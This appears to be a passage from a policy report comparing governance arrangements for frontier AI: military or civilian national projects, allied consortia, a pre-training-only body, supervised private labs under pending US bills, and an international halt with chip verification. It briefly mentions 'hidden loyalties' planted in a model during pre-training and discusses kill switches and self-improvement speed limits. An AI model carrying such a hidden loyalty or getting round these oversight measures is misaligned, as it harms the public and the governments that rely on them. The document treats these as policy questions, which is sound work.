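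NASA shows how much a civilian agency can take over from the military. Congress created it in 1958, and within two years it had acquired the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Wernher von Braun's rocket team from the Army. The armed forces kept the spy satellites. The Air Force had no command over NASA, but it still influenced the design of the space shuttle. NASA needed the Air Force's political support for the program, so it gave the shuttle a larger cargo bay and different wings to suit Air Force missions.

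A civilian AI department could drift the same way, with the Pentagon as its largest customer, or it could lose custody through a series of exceptions, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. It would have one advantage over the Commission, because bombs stay useful for decades but models are soon out of date. If the department gave the armed forces only copies of finished models, and never the means to train new ones, they would depend on it for replacements. Congress could also require a public count of the copies. Neither measure would stop a president who wanted to merge the department with the Pentagon, since both organizations would answer to the president.

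### The allied partnership

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. He argues first that allies could share the debt. In 2024 he expected a single frontier training run to cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and the cluster of chips used for it to cost about ten times as much. Allies also have things America lacks, such as the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that make advanced chips.

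Many people call such a plan a "CERN for AI", but Belfield thinks the comparison fails because frontier AI has far more military use than particle physics. He prefers the F-35 fighter program, in which Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft and allied governments join in tiers. A country's tier reflects how much it pays and determines how much technology it receives, which subcontracts it can bid for and when its aircraft arrive. He admits that the program is notorious for delays and overspending. It is also a Pentagon program, so his preferred precedent is a military project that allies joined. An allied AI partnership would be civilian only if its founding agreement made it so.

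The partnership would grow in five phases:

1. The partners agree on a pilot project.
2. They run it.
3. They raise their investment gradually, depending on the results.
4. They fold in the remaining projects.
5. They seek agreements with adversaries.

The partners could stop after the third phase and still have private labs to compare their work with. The fourth phase would remove those labs and bring back most of the dangers of a centralized project. Leaving adversaries until last also means China would watch the West merge its AI programs for years before anyone offered it terms.

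Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five of them (legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding an adversarial race), second on security and last on feasibility. The national project comes last on peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a race, and putting an army in charge would presumably make it worse on all three. Belfield based the ranks on his own judgment, not on data. With equal weights, the ranks add up to 10 for the allied project and 16 for each of the others, where lower is better. But feasibility shouldn't count as just one property among seven, because the other six matter only if someone can set the project up.

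Under this plan, the partners would share ownership, training and custody, and in principle also release and use. One way to enforce this is to design the chips so that a training run can't start until every partner has approved it cryptographically. Belfield compares this to distributing a veto. The hardware needed more development when he wrote, and a partner with an urgent military need would press for a way around the approval requirement.

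### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* is much more specific about who would decide what. Its model is Intelsat, the consortium that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Other countries, including China, could buy in later.

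The project would own its models and hire one or more companies to build them. Members would agree not to train models outside the project with more than 10^27 operations without its approval. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The project would encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, and each founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centers. Countries outside the project that followed its rules would get a share of the profits, paid access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

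Votes would be proportional to shares, except that shares held by companies would carry no votes. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders would hold 15% between them, and 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing. The remaining 23% would be for sale, partly to companies. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the vote. These include which company to hire, when to deploy a model and what limits to put on its behavior, such as forbidding loyalty to any one country or person.

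If all the shares voted, the United States and the other founders would together have 67% of the votes, barely enough for a major decision, so the United States would need every other founder or some later members. But if companies bought the whole 23%, and neither those shares nor the reserved 10% carried votes, the American 52% would become 52/67, or about 78%, of the remaining votes, enough for the United States to decide everything by itself. Forethought's summary of the plan guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree. That condition matters more than the percentages to anyone worried about one country's army taking over the project, but Forethought's draft treaty leaves it out.

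Even the full version depends on American restraint. A host government can send soldiers into half the data centers, and Forethought concedes that Washington might refuse to let foreigners hold kill switches. As a fallback, it proposes that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. Defense ministries would probably ask first whether members' armed forces may use the models, and the draft treaty doesn't settle that either.

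Washington might join for the money, the foreign researchers and guaranteed priority access to chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or to build a rival "Airbus for AGI". Forethought tentatively considers the project desirable and feasible, but has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal. It now thinks it more likely that AI progress will be less explosive than it feared, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems safe. Either would make well-regulated private development look better.

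Researchers at the University of Oxford have drawn up an Airbus-style blueprint for middle powers. Countries too small to compete with the United States or China alone would pool their money, chips and researchers. They would hold all five powers jointly, without depending on an American majority. Airbus is an encouraging precedent, since it began as a European answer to Boeing and now has most of the market. But it had decades to catch up, and judging by Belfield's figures, entering the AI race seems to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The project would also add another competitor to that race, and its members would still rely on American chip designs.

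### One body that only pre-trains

A central body could do only pre-training and safety testing, as Forethought suggested in its essay on merging the Western labs. It would then decide when a more capable model was built, while the companies that refined and sold the model would decide most of what it refused to do and what it cost.

Such a split would weaken the main economic objection to a central project, because customers could still switch suppliers. It would be less effective against hidden loyalties, because a loyalty planted during pre-training might survive the companies' changes to the model.

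The difficulty is deciding who holds the weights, because a company that wants to change a model deeply needs either a copy of them or access to a machine that has one. If the body gave copies to ten companies and each had an independent 5% chance of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The body could instead run the companies' training jobs on its own computers, which would keep the weights in one place but expose each company's data and methods to the body. A hospital's supplier might accept that if a civilian agency ran the body, but it might be less willing to send patient records to a military computer if the Army did.

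The boundary between the stages is also less firm than the plan needs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the gain from improvements made after pre-training at a factor of about three each year at the time it was written. A company could therefore make a model that the body considered safe considerably more capable. The body would need to limit post-training too, which would mean regulating the companies it supplied.

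### Private labs under public supervision

Regulating private development requires no new laboratory. The companies keep ownership, control of training and custody of the models, while the government gains some power to stop them. The most prominent advocate, Dario Amodei, has a stake in the outcome because his company would be among those regulated.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and government power to control the pace of frontier development, including by blocking risky training. He still rejects a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible and does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

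The newest part is a speed limit, under which a lab that finished a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). A fixed wait matters more the faster a lab builds each generation. A lab that takes 90 days per generation can produce about four a year with no wait, 3.5 with a 14-day wait and two with a 90-day wait. If AI cuts the building time to ten days, the same lab could produce about 36 a year with no wait, 15 with a 14-day wait and fewer than four with a 90-day wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait would therefore do little to limit the rapid self-improvement that most worries Amodei, but the 90-day wait, the longest he suggests, would do much more.

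Terry reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Part of the reason may be a leaked Anthropic draft bill from a month earlier. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was weaker than a bill already before Congress and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organizations asked for binding standards set by the government, not the companies.

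Three bills would give the government some of that power. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The table shows each bill's status at the start of December.

| Bill | Status | What the government could block | Who tests the models | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
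| FRONTIER Act | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan; no Republican now formally on the bill | Models it finds dangerous | Licensed private verifiers | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff on December 3 | Release of any advanced model that lacks approval | Private verifiers | Approval comes at release, after training |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Release of unacceptably dangerous models, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits | Government evaluators inside the companies | Most measures start after 18 months |

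The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July with a Republican co-sponsor, already let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only within a company, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). It would also have stopped states from passing new laws on some of the same subjects. California, New York and Illinois already have such laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

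The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in regulating development. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing center require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities, or the inputs to their research, within set limits, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. The Act would also require tests before a company uses a new model internally. The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. One of the Act's sponsors calls the draft "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

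The stage at which a regulator can intervene also affects the military. A law that requires approval only before public release might let a lab give an unreleased model to the NSA without approval, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Tests before internal use would come early enough to prevent this. Congress would still have to specify whether a Commerce Department order applies to a copy that the Pentagon already holds. If the order doesn't apply, the armed forces could become the only users of models that officials consider too dangerous for anyone else.

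Supervision is weakest when the supervisors depend on the president, who could tell the commerce secretary not to issue an order, or to issue one against a company the president dislikes. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, acting without a statute, has already told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. A law could at least give companies grounds to sue. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which improves the bills' chances, but the bills would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

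### An agreement to halt

The agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in November 2025 would stop the race by ending frontier training for companies, ministries and armies alike. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 operations and supervise runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ceiling is one hundredth of the level at which July's FRONTIER Act began to regulate. People could go on using existing models.

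Neither side would trust the other, so most of the plan is about verification. Governments would register advanced chips and move any cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored sites. The limit is low so that a cluster small enough to go unmonitored would take years to reach the ceiling. If each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need around five years, while a hidden site with 100,000 chips would need seven hours.

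Some features of AI hardware would make inspectors' work easier. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometers of the sender. A site with 100,000 chips would draw well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

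Better algorithms would let a given number of chips do more, so the agreement also bans research that moves toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. This ban would be much harder to verify, because a few researchers with a good idea would be far easier to miss than a data center. Governments would have to decide which papers and experiments fall under the ban and watch the people capable of such work, which would seriously restrict ordinary science.

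The halt would also have to bind armed forces, since an exemption for military research would give each side reason to assume the other was using it. Inspectors would need to enter bases, which military leaders have rarely welcomed. If a country refused to join, the members would have to choose between accepting the danger and coercing that country, perhaps by sabotaging or attacking its data centers.

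The largest loss from halting development would be whatever medicine, science and growth the next models would have brought. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. The idea has reached Congress in Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence permanently, but a ban in one country would leave other countries free to continue.

### The options compared

In the table, "evidence" means that an entry rests mainly on past events, and "judgment" means that it rests on argument. Most of the evidence concerns private labs, because they are the only arrangement in the table that has produced frontier AI. The two historical entries come from nuclear projects.

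| Arrangement | Theft | Concentration of power | Provocation of rivals | Outside checks | Speed of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military control | Judgment: hard to rob, but the most attractive target | Judgment: highest | Judgment: highest | Evidence: very weak; the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from most of Congress | Judgment: fast in the armed forces, slow elsewhere |
| Sequestered facility | Judgment: protects weights better than know-how | Judgment: depends on who controls what leaves | Judgment: high unless rivals can inspect it | Judgment: weak unless inspectors are independent | Judgment: slow |
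| Civilian national project | Judgment: similar to an army's if equally well guarded | Judgment: high, though an army would need the department's help | Judgment: somewhat lower than for an army | Evidence: weak; the Atomic Energy Commission kept strict secrecy | Judgment: slower than companies, faster than an army |
| Allied or international project | Judgment: more sites and staff to guard | Judgment: lower if partners' vetoes hold | Judgment: low among partners, uncertain for China | Judgment: good for member governments, less so for the public | Judgment: slow to start |
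| Supervised private labs | Evidence: thieves have taken trade secrets; no publicly confirmed theft of frontier weights | Evidence: several labs compete, though executives hold great power | Judgment: lowest of the options that keep building | Evidence: outside evaluators published critical findings in 2026 | Evidence: fast; OpenAI alone has more than a billion weekly users |
| Agreement to halt | Judgment: few new models to steal; old ones remain exposed | Judgment: preserves the current leaders' position | Judgment: low among members, high toward a country that refuses | Judgment: good for chips, poor for research | Judgment: existing models spread, stronger ones do not arrive |
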